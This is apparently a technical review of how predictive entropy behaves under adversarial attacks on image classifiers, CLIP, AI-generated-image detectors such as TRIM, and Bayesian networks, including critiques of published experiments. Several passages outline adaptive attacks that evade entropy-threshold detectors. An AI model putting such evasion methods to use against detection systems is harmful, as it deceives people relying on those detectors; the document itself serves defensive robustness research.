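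The L2 attack failed even though its budget allowed perturbations that would have worked. PGD with an L2 budget of 2.0 left the reinforcement-trained network with 69% accuracy, while PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 reduced it to 16%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within that L∞ budget has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The L2 attack could therefore have used any perturbation the L∞ attack found, but it missed most of them.

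The supervised network's accuracy under the same L∞ attack was 13%, so the two networks were almost equally vulnerable. Attacks built on the supervised network also reduced the other network's accuracy to 8%. High entropy after an attack can therefore mean the attacker searched badly, and a better search might lower it. A higher entropy curve also does not by itself make attacks easier to detect, because a detector has to compare attacked images with clean images from the same network.

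### Curves that rise and then fall

The two-class rule predicts that entropy first rises and then falls as the budget grows. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports a curve of this shape for two CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM, but the curve is not evidence for the rule because it shows a different kind of entropy. That entropy measures how predictable the wrong class is when an attacked image is misclassified, and it does not use the classifier's output probabilities. In its simplest version, every wrong class is equally likely, so each misclassified image adds the same amount and the total is proportional to the number of errors. If a network made a fully confident error on every image, this measure would be at its highest while the average predictive entropy was zero.

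Pan and colleagues say entropy later fell because larger perturbations restored some correct predictions. One network correctly classified a photograph of a frog, misclassified it as a deer at a budget of 0.1, and classified it as a frog again at 0.2. This can happen with FGSM because it takes a single step in a direction computed at the clean image, and a longer step can pass all the way through the wrong class's region. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, entropy rose and then levelled off, which they attribute to nearly every image being misclassified by then.

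*Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) plots predictive entropy against perturbation size. On the first five classes of CIFAR-10, all the methods it compared were overconfident under attack, even though most were meant to represent uncertainty about the network's weights.

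## CLIP, an image-text model whose entropy falls under attack

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, compares images with written descriptions, so a user can choose the classes after training, whereas the CIFAR classifiers learned a fixed list of classes from labelled photographs. Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP on 16 datasets and found that a budget of 1/255 was enough to lower its predictive entropy on most of them. Ma and colleagues had also found that entropy fell in CIFAR classifiers under strong attacks.

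### How CLIP turns an image into class probabilities

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs.

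To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine similarity c_k between the image and the prompt for class k, divides it by a temperature τ, and applies the softmax:

p_k = exp(c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j / τ)

This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP learned the temperature τ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the similarity multiplier, 1/τ, at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the multiplier in use as 100, so τ is 0.01.

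Such a low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 0.022 between the cosine similarities gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If 100 classes are equally similar to an image, the entropy is 4.61 nats. An attack that raises one of those similarities by 0.05 increases that class's probability from 1% to 60% and lowers the entropy to 2.51 nats. At a temperature of 0.07, the same change would lower the entropy only to 4.60 nats.

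Attacks on CLIP seem to change the similarities in this way. *CLIPure* (2025) ranked words by their similarity to an image and found that the similarities were fairly stable across ranks for clean images. For attacked images, the wrong categories at the top of the ranking had abnormally high similarities.

CLIP's calibration depends on its training data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's reputation for good calibration mainly to models trained on OpenAI's own dataset, and reports that models trained on another dataset, LAION-80M, were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Lu and colleagues' main experiments used CLIP-B/32, an OpenAI model, so the fall in entropy occurred in the better-calibrated group.

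### Accuracy and entropy fall together

Lu and colleagues ran PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, with 100 steps and a budget of 1/255. All three lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy on most datasets, though the size of the drops varied by dataset and attack.

The table shows CLIP's accuracy on eight of the datasets. The last column, which is calculated rather than measured, gives the range in which the average clean entropy must lie if CLIP's average confidence on the dataset equals its accuracy.

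| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner | Implied clean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 97.0% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 0.03–0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 0.13–0.63 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 87.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.13–0.83 |
| Food101 | 101 | 83.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.18–1.18 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.53–3.50 |
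| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.65–0.69 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 42.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85–1.94 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.60–4.17 |

Average accuracy across all 16 datasets fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD and 4.1% under Carlini–Wagner. The paper's tables give different averages for AutoAttack, 0.5% in one place and 5.6% in others, but the attack nearly always succeeded by either figure.

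Lu and colleagues plot the entropy change for each dataset, but in the text they do not name the datasets where entropy did not fall. They also do not test whether clean entropy or the number of classes explains the difference.

The calculated ranges suggest that whether an attack raises or lowers entropy should depend partly on the clean entropy. If an attack left every image in STL10 and FGVC Aircraft with a confidence of 0.9 in a wrong class, average entropy would rise on STL10, from at most 0.20 nats to at least 0.33, and fall on FGVC Aircraft, from at least 1.60 nats to at most 0.78. The exceptions, where entropy rises, are therefore most likely to be datasets on which CLIP was already very confident, unless the attack makes it even more confident. This prediction is based on arithmetic and could fail for a dataset on which CLIP is badly calibrated.

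The number of classes is probably a weaker guide. It sets the maximum entropy, but STL10 and EuroSAT both have ten classes and very different implied entropies. Differences in class count also complicate comparisons between datasets. Lu and colleagues describe PCAM and EuroSAT as having the highest predictive uncertainty, yet PCAM has only two classes, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats. Their ranking makes more sense if they divided each entropy by its maximum.

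### Reading the logits as evidence

Lu and colleagues base their repair on how well an image matches the prompts overall, which the softmax discards. An image that matches every prompt well can therefore have the same entropy as one that matches every prompt badly.

To keep this information, they treat CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter per class, which they read as the amount of evidence for that class:

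α_k = exp((c_k + 1) / τ′)

The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the total evidence, α_0. If τ′ equals CLIP's own temperature, these probabilities equal CLIP's softmax output. Lu and colleagues set τ′ to 0.07, which makes the probabilities flatter than that output.

The Dirichlet distribution separates two kinds of uncertainty. Class ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) is the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from it. Lack of evidence (epistemic uncertainty) is K / (α_0 + K), where K is the number of classes. With two classes and evidence of (2, 2), the ambiguity is 0.58 nats and the lack of evidence is 0.33. With evidence of (200, 200), the predicted probabilities are still even and the ambiguity is 0.69 nats, but the lack of evidence falls to 0.005.

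In CLIP, the second measure may not capture unfamiliarity very well. It equals 1 / (1 + the average evidence per class), so adding prompts unrelated to the image raises it. Lu and colleagues report that it is low on PCAM and EuroSAT, although they describe these as the datasets furthest from CLIP's training images. This may be because each has only a few classes, with similar prompts that all match the image about equally well.

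The total evidence also has a weakness as an attack detector. For a fixed set of classes, it ranks images in the same order as an energy score computed at the same temperature, and energy did no better than confidence at detecting PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. An attack that raises the image's similarity to one wrong class and leaves the other similarities unchanged increases the total evidence, so the attacked image looks better supported than the clean one.

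### Fine-tuning on the shape and strength of clean predictions

Lu and colleagues therefore retrain the image encoder, using a method they call UCAT, and leave the text encoder unchanged. At each step they attack a training image with PGD and minimise

L = classification loss on the attacked image + λ · KL(Dir(α_adv) ‖ Dir(α)).

The second term measures how far the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution is from the clean image's. It penalises changes in the total evidence and in the relative evidence for different classes, such as "wolf" and "dog". The main version trains on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

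Fine-tuning reversed the usual direction of the entropy change. Entropy was lowest for the original CLIP on clean images, higher for the fine-tuned model on clean images, and highest for the fine-tuned model on attacked images. A detector would have to rely on the gap between the fine-tuned model's clean and attacked entropy, which is smaller than the gap between the original model's clean entropy and the fine-tuned model's attacked entropy.

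The next table compares UCAT's average accuracy on the 16 datasets with that of four earlier fine-tuning methods. TeCoA trains the model to match attacked images to the prompt for the correct class, and FARE keeps the vectors of attacked images close to those of the clean images. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR add constraints on the model's predictions and attention.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
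|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
| FARE | 53.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.7% | 31.6% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 31.6% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

UCAT and TGA-ZSR have almost the same robust accuracy, so UCAT's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 4.3 percentage points higher but still about ten points below the original CLIP's. Training on the larger ImageNet dataset reduced this gap to 4.4 points (60.5% against CLIP's 64.9% on 15 datasets).

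UCAT did worse than some rivals on PCAM and EuroSAT, which Lu and colleagues attribute to CLIP's limited ability to recognize such images before fine-tuning. But the rivals' scores may overstate how well they classify these images. On PCAM, TGA-ZSR was 49.9% accurate on clean images and 48.0% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 51.2% and 29.5% for UCAT. A model that gives every image the same label would score about 50% on this two-class dataset, and no attack could change its predictions.

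To measure calibration, Lu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 2/255 on models trained with a stronger attack. UCAT had a lower expected calibration error than the other fine-tuning methods and the highest robust accuracy. Its two uncertainty measures were also better at identifying wrong predictions, which is a different task from identifying attacked images.

They computed ambiguity at a temperature of 0.01 and lack of evidence at 0.07, because lack of evidence is almost zero at 0.01. They argue that changing the temperature changes only the size of the values, not their order, so it can't affect the AUROC. The order of the classes within one image does stay the same, but an AUROC depends on the order of different images, which can change. For example, with two classes, an image with similarities of 0.29 and 0.10 has more total evidence at a temperature of 0.01 than an image with similarities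 of 0.25 and 0.25, but less at 0.07.

### How much the Dirichlet term contributes

At first sight, an ablation that removes or replaces parts of the method supports the Dirichlet term. The classification loss alone gave 43.8% clean accuracy and 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a penalty on changes in the softmax probabilities gave 45.1% and 28.8%, while the Dirichlet penalty gave 54.2% and 30.6%.

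Another experiment suggests that much of this gain depends on the temperature.

| τ′ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.0% | 28.9% |
| 0.05 | 46.7% | 29.8% |
| 0.07 | 54.2% | 30.6% |
| 0.10 | 55.2% | 27.9% |

The Dirichlet penalty did no better than the softmax penalty at 0.01, the temperature CLIP normally uses. A softmax penalty at 0.07 might therefore recover some of the benefit. The experiment can't show whether it would, because changing τ′ also changes the size of the Dirichlet penalty relative to the classification loss.

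The cause of the rise in entropy under attack is also unclear. Lu and colleagues compare UCAT's entropy with the original CLIP's, but any fine-tuning that makes a model harder to attack could raise entropy by leaving attacked images closer to the decision boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that a different fine-tuning method also avoided overconfident errors, especially under AutoAttack. Measuring the entropy of TeCoA or TGA-ZSR under the same attacks would help separate the effect of the Dirichlet penalty from that of robustness in general.

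### Attackers who know the method

Lu and colleagues also tested UCAT against two other attacks, CAA and A³, at a budget of 2/255. The version trained for that budget was 22.2% accurate under CAA and 22.1% under A³, compared with 20.7% under AutoAttack. The paper calls both attacks adaptive, but neither targets UCAT's uncertainty measures. An attacker who knew the method could search for a perturbation that causes an error with low entropy, or one with the same total evidence as a clean image. The paper doesn't test such an attack, so its results don't show whether UCAT's entropy would still be higher under one.

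Other CLIP defences leave the model unchanged and check each incoming image for signs of an attack. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds a border to each image and flags the image if the cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors before and after is below 0.8. It uses entropy only for flagged images, making several altered copies of each, keeping those with the lowest entropy, and adjusting the border to lower their entropy further. On eight datasets, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.0% to 39.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.1%.

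*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* introduces CLIP-MAD, an attack designed with knowledge of how defences of this type work. It targets their assumption that clean and attacked images differ in a way that can be used to decide when to change CLIP's prediction. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of these defences.

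## Detectors of AI-generated images, with thresholds on both sides

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, so the two-class rule applies to it. The rule implies that attacks can leave entropy unusually high or unusually low, depending on how far they push the image past the decision boundary. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* introduces a defence called TRIM that checks for both.

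Adversarial perturbations easily fool these detectors. *RAID* (2025) is a benchmark of adversarial images made by attacking several detectors at once. It builds on the finding that a perturbation computed for one detector often fools others. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer found that detectors that compare an image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026).

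A threshold on high entropy alone catches too few of these attacks. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) tested such a threshold on a ResNet-50 detector, whose output they averaged over 20 passes with random units switched off. It caught 46 to 49% of the errors caused by FGSM but about 28% of those caused by PGD, the stronger attack.

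### Feature shifts

The TRIM researchers first tried adversarial training, which mostly failed. On two datasets of real and generated images, most of the resulting detectors were only 50 to 60% accurate on clean images. The training loss often stayed near 0.69 (log 2), the loss of a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half. Such a classifier has maximum entropy on every image, so its entropy can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

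The paper attributes the failure to a loss of mutual information between the network's internal features and the correct labels. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

However, the researchers estimated it as the label entropy minus the classification loss. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the label entropy is log 2, so a loss of log 2 automatically gives an estimate of zero. The estimate can't explain the failure because it is calculated from the same loss.

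The researchers also used ordinary training on ResNet-50 networks, with the two image-detection datasets and photographs of cats and dogs. They attacked the networks with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how far each image's features moved. The features moved further in the detectors than in the cat-and-dog classifier, even at small budgets. Successful attacks caused most of this movement, while failed attacks moved the features much less. The comparison between tasks is rough, because the size of a shift depends on the scale of each network's features.

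### From feature shifts to entropy

A deployed detector never sees the image as it was before the attack, so it can't measure the shift. The paper therefore offers a proposition that connects the shift to entropy. Let Z be the clean image's features, ΔZ the shift, Z̃ = Z + ΔZ the attacked image's features and ỹ the detector's output. The proposition is

H(ỹ|Z̃) ≈ H(ỹ|ΔZ) if the attack succeeds, and

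H(ỹ|Z̃) ≈ H(ỹ|Z) if it fails.

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, which anyone can compute from the softmax output. The derivation assumes that adding the clean features Z and the shift ΔZ loses no information relevant to the output, and that the two share almost no information about the output. It also assumes that the shift dominates the output when an attack succeeds and the clean features dominate when it fails.

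The last two assumptions come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022), in which Zhou, Wang and colleagues assume without proof that the effects of an image and its adversarial noise are mutually exclusive. In their measurements, attacked images depended more on the noise and less on the original image than clean images did, but the difference was small until they trained their estimators to enlarge it.

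The assumption about shared information fails in a simple case. Suppose half the images are real, half are generated, and an attack makes the detector confidently reverse every correct prediction. The clean features Z determine the attacked output, because it is always the opposite of the original prediction. If the direction of the attack can be read from the shift ΔZ, then ΔZ determines the output too. Z and ΔZ therefore share all log 2 nats of information about the output, but the derivation assumes they share almost none. Both approximations hold in this case, so they do not distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

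The proposition also does not determine whether entropy rises or falls. The case for two thresholds depends on the two-class rule and the measured entropies.

### High entropy and low entropy

The researchers compared the entropy of attacked and clean images on two detectors, CNNSpot and UnivFD. Successful white-box attacks, such as a repeated version of FGSM and a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, tended to produce low entropy. Successful black-box attacks often produced high entropy. These included Square, which changes random square regions, and Pixle, which rearranges pixels.

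The paper attributes this difference to access to gradients, but white-box attacks such as DeepFool can also stop near the decision boundary, so where an attack stops explains the difference better.

The researchers plotted failed attacks separately. None came from the two gradient attacks, which always succeeded. Under the two-class rule, a failed attack can raise entropy substantially, although the proposition suggests that entropy stays near its clean value. For example, an attack that reduces the margin from 8 to 0.5 fails but raises entropy from 0.003 to 0.66 nats.

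### How TRIM works

TRIM adds two checks to an existing detector without retraining it:

1. It computes the entropy of the detector's output. If the entropy is below a lower bound or above an upper bound, TRIM returns the opposite label and stops.
2. Otherwise, it alters the image slightly and runs the detector again. If the KL divergence between the original output and the new one exceeds a threshold, TRIM returns the opposite label. If not, it keeps the original one.

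The researchers set the entropy bounds by hand for each detector. Two-class entropy depends only on the size of the margin, so each pair of bounds is equivalent to a range of accepted margins, calculated in the last column.

| Detector | What it looks for | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Accepted margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Traces of the generator across the image | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 | 3.9 to 38 |
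| UnivFD | Differences in CLIP's image features | 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 | 0.9 to 17 |
| FreqNet | High-frequency patterns | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.2 | 2.9 to 50 |
| NPR | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.1 | 3.9 to 62 |

The lower bounds are so small that the software must store the less likely class's probability directly. Otherwise, 32-bit rounding would make the entropy appear zero on many images that TRIM should accept.

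The bounds also depend on the detector's temperature. If an engineer calibrated CNNSpot with a temperature of 4, keeping the same accepted range would require bounds of about 0.0007 and 0.59 nats. With the old bounds, TRIM would invert the label of every image whose original margin was below 15.5.

For CNNSpot and UnivFD, the second check blurs, crops and mirrors the image, and uses a KL threshold of 1. When the original prediction is nearly certain, the divergence exceeds 1 if the probability of that class falls below about 0.37 on the altered image, which means the predicted class has changed. For FreqNet and NPR, TRIM only mirrors the image, because blurring and resizing would destroy the patterns these detectors use.

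According to the paper, manual thresholds are a limitation, but one set of them generalises well across datasets. FreqNet is a partial exception because its KL thresholds differ between the two training datasets.

### Accuracy under attack

The main tests used two datasets. One has 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an older image generator. The other is a sample of the same size from GenImage, which covers eight generators. The attacks in the table had an L∞ budget of 8/255, except Carlini–Wagner, which used the L2 norm and κ = 10. Without a defence, each of these attacks reduced accuracy to about 1% or less.

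| Dataset and detector | Clean, no defence | Clean, TRIM | PGD, TRIM | Carlini–Wagner, TRIM | AutoAttack, TRIM | Square, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN: CNNSpot | 99.9% | 98.9% | 100% | 82.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| ProGAN: UnivFD | 98.8% | 98.2% | 100% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| ProGAN: FreqNet | 95.8% | 93.5% | 95.1% | 73.5% | 61.0% | 69.8% |
| ProGAN: NPR | 95.7% | 92.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 99.4% |
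| GenImage: CNNSpot | 95.5% | 89.6% | 100% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| GenImage: UnivFD | 91.8% | 85.2% | 100% | 60.3% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| GenImage: FreqNet | 95.8% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GenImage: NPR | 95.4% | 92.0% | 99.7% | 75.9% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

Across six attacks, TRIM's average accuracy was 92% on ProGAN and 84% on GenImage, compared with 58% and 55% for the next-best defences. These averages include FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack that left FreqNet's accuracy on ProGAN unchanged even without a defence. The paper calls the loss of accuracy on clean images minor. That is fair for ProGAN, where the loss was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but less so for GenImage, where it was 3.4 to 10.1 points.

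TRIM was often more accurate on PGD images than on clean ones. The difference was largest when the researchers tested ProGAN-trained detectors on images from other generators without changing the thresholds. On GenImage, CNNSpot with TRIM was 54.8% accurate on clean images, little better than chance, but 100% accurate on PGD images.

This happens because PGD uses the correct label to decide which way to push the image. It drives the output far towards the wrong class, even if the detector was already wrong, so inverting the output recovers the label the attacker used. The 100% therefore measures how consistently PGD overshoots, and is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises generated images.

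### Attacks that land between the bounds

An attacker who knows the bounds can aim for an entropy between them. A Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 10 that stops at a margin of 10 produces a predictive entropy of about 0.0005 nats, which is within the bounds for all four detectors. TRIM must then rely on its second check, which may explain why the Carlini–Wagner results on GenImage average only 71%.

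The researchers also ran two attacks that they call adaptive: PGD with a budget of 1/255, and Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0. The entropy check alone averaged only 14 to 37% accuracy against them, depending on the detector and dataset. Adding the second check raised this to 58 to 91%.

The κ = 0 result is surprising, because an attack that stops at a near-tie leaves an entropy of about 0.69 nats, above every upper bound. Yet CNNSpot with the entropy check was only 4% accurate on ProGAN under this attack. At least 95% of the images must have been misclassified with an entropy between the bounds, which requires a margin of at least 3.9. Perhaps the attack took steps large enough to push the images well past the decision boundary.

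Both attacks are standard ones with weaker settings, and neither includes entropy or the KL divergence in its objective or accounts for the random image changes. A stronger test would search for a misclassified image whose margin lies in the accepted range and that keeps its wrong label after blurring, cropping and mirroring. The consistency detector for CIFAR-10 lost much of its accuracy under an attack of this kind.

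### Inverting the label creates new attacks

TRIM also lets an attack cause an error without crossing the decision boundary. Suppose CNNSpot correctly labels an image as generated, with a margin of 10. Reducing the margin to 3 raises the entropy to 0.19 nats, above the upper bound, so TRIM changes the label to "real". The attack has to lower the margin by only 7, whereas it would have to lower it by more than 10 to fool the undefended detector.

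Another attack would make the detector even more certain that a generated image is generated. If the margin in favour of "generated" exceeds 38, the entropy falls below the lower bound and TRIM again returns "real". The second check can't correct either error, because TRIM has already stopped. The results under PGD suggest that an attack can achieve such margins, since many images seem to end up below the lower bound even when they start on the other side of the decision boundary. The paper does not test these attacks.

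A system that sent flagged images to a person would be less vulnerable to both attacks. They would take up a reviewer's time, but neither would make the system automatically certify a generated image as real.

In a later paper from the same group, *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026) replace the thresholds with a trained classifier. They keep the detector's features fixed and train new final layers to recognise four classes: clean real, clean generated, attacked real and attacked generated.

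The new layers did best against the kind of attack they had been trained on. With CNNSpot, training only on attacks that maximise the loss gave 95.9% accuracy under PGD and 58.7% under Carlini–Wagner. Training only on attacks that search for the decision boundary gave 35.5% under PGD and 87.9% under Carlini–Wagner, and lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 77.7%. An even mixture gave 83.5% under PGD, 71.9% under Carlini–Wagner and 88.2% on clean images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong adaptive attack can still make the features of an attacked image overlap with those of clean images.

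### Why the method may not work with many classes

Inverting a label works only with two classes. If a thousand-class classifier wrongly labels an image as a wolf, 999 other labels remain, and the entropy doesn't indicate which is correct. The system could still reject the image, but it could not correct the label this way.

The bounds would also separate attacks from clean images less well if clean images varied widely in entropy. A near-tie between two classes has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, roughly seven times CNNSpot's upper bound of 0.1 nats. But if 95% of a classifier's clean images had entropies between 0.05 and 3 nats, bounds that accepted those images would also accept a near-tie, as well as a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.9, which has an entropy of at least 0.33 nats. Narrower bounds would catch more attacks but flag many clean images. CLIP's estimated clean entropy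 on aircraft photographs averages 1.60 to 4.17 nats, which suggests that such wide ranges are realistic.

More classes also give the attacker more ways to reach an accepted entropy. With a thousand classes, the attacker can keep a wrong class at a probability of 0.6 and vary the entropy from 0.67 to 3.44 nats by redistributing the remaining 0.4 among the other classes.

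## Bayesian networks, dropout and evidential models

A single network can make a confident error that its output does not reveal. Disagreement among several networks trained on the same data could expose an attack that lowers the entropy of each one, since they may not all make the same error, but strong attacks usually fool the sampled networks together. The best-known result in favour of using disagreement to detect attacks came from code with serious errors.

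### Total entropy, expected entropy and disagreement

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Averaging over the whole distribution is infeasible for large networks, so engineers draw T sets of weights, run the input through the network with each set, and average the class probabilities. Two common approximations are Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units on each pass through one trained network, and deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points.

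If q_t is the output with the t-th set of weights and p̄ is the average output, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(q_t) + I

H(p̄) is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the correct label. It measures how much the networks disagree and is zero if they all give the same probabilities.

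The table works this out for two networks and two classes, in nats.

| Outputs of the two networks | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.105, 0.895) | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.058 |
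| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same total entropy, but only the second shows disagreement. Smith and Gal used this difference to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. They blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the pixels gave images unlike any digit, while blending the codes an autoencoder assigns them gave plausible but ambiguous digits. Total entropy was high for both, but disagreement peaked only for the pixel blends.

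Entropy cannot be negative, so disagreement cannot exceed total entropy. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that lowers total entropy therefore also lowers this upper limit on disagreement. With two classes and an average confidence of 0.99, disagreement can be at most 0.056 nats.

Disagreement between networks can rise while total entropy falls. If two networks both output (0.6, 0.4) and an attack changes their outputs to (0.2, 0.8) and (0.01, 0.99), total entropy halves, but disagreement rises from zero to 0.058 nats. If the attack continues until both networks output (0.01, 0.99), disagreement returns to zero.

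### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal compared the two measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer, and ran 20 dropout passes per image. The task was to distinguish attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM, which adds momentum to BIM. The L∞ budgets were 5 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

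The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

| Attack | Budget | Entropy, no dropout | Total entropy, dropout | Disagreement, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGSM | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Under BIM and MIM, an attacked image had lower total entropy than an unattacked one in 93 to 95% of random pairs. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network and so had high entropy before any attack. Disagreement was the only measure that scored well above chance, and only against BIM and MIM. Against FGSM, its AUROC fell to about 0.49 when they counted only attacks that changed the label.

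Smith and Gal also found that a dropout network can be confident about meaningless images far from the training data. They used an autoencoder to map handwritten digits onto a plane, turned points across the plane back into images, and measured the network's uncertainty on each one. Some regions far from the training data produced meaningless images that the network classified confidently, including one it labelled as a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that dropout samples only weights close to a single good solution, and so misses other solutions that would give different answers. Combining several dropout networks with different starting points removed some of these regions of misplaced confidence.

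### Errors in the code

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors. One was that batch normalisation had been left in training mode, so it rescaled a layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch. The clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so an image's score could depend on which group it belonged to.

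The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although the images used a scale of 0 to 255. This erased most of their content, so they looked very similar and had very low disagreement.

The clipping could account for most of disagreement's apparent success. Suppose half the unattacked images were noisy and always had lower disagreement than attacked images, while disagreement separated the clean half from attacked images no better than chance. The AUROC would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, slightly above the best reported figure of 0.728.

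The third error weakened the attacks. The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software applied a softmax to them again, which turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27).

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more images, whereas it should rise if a detector rejects attacked images first. Disagreement did no better than total entropy. They did not recompute the AUROCs, so the corrected value of the 0.728 AUROC is unknown.

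*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) also found that disagreement across dropout passes failed to detect attacked images on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was below 0.5 under both BIM and MIM, so attacked images tended to produce less disagreement than clean ones. Dropout disagreement performed almost identically to the entropy of an ordinary network.

### Stronger tests of Bayesian networks

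An attack on several sampled networks should target their averaged prediction. Some evaluations instead average the gradients of the individual networks' losses, which Feng and colleagues describe as a weaker attack. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9 to the correct class. Their average loss is 3.14, but their averaged prediction is still correct, with a probability of 0.6. In a two-class problem, if all three assigned 0.4 to the correct class, the average loss would be only 0.92, but the averaged prediction would be wrong.

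An attack that maximises the average loss therefore favours the outcome in which it fails. That outcome also has 0.456 nats of disagreement, while the successful one has none. A badly designed attack can make Bayesian networks look both more robust and better at detecting attacks than they are. Feng and colleagues re-evaluated a Bayesian network that earlier work had reported to be 97% accurate on MNIST under PGD. After they corrected this error and others, its measured accuracy was 2%.

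They then tested four ways of sampling weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) matches the true distribution most closely but is too slow for large networks. The others were dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true one by comparing distributions over either the weights ("weight-based") or the network's outputs ("function-based").

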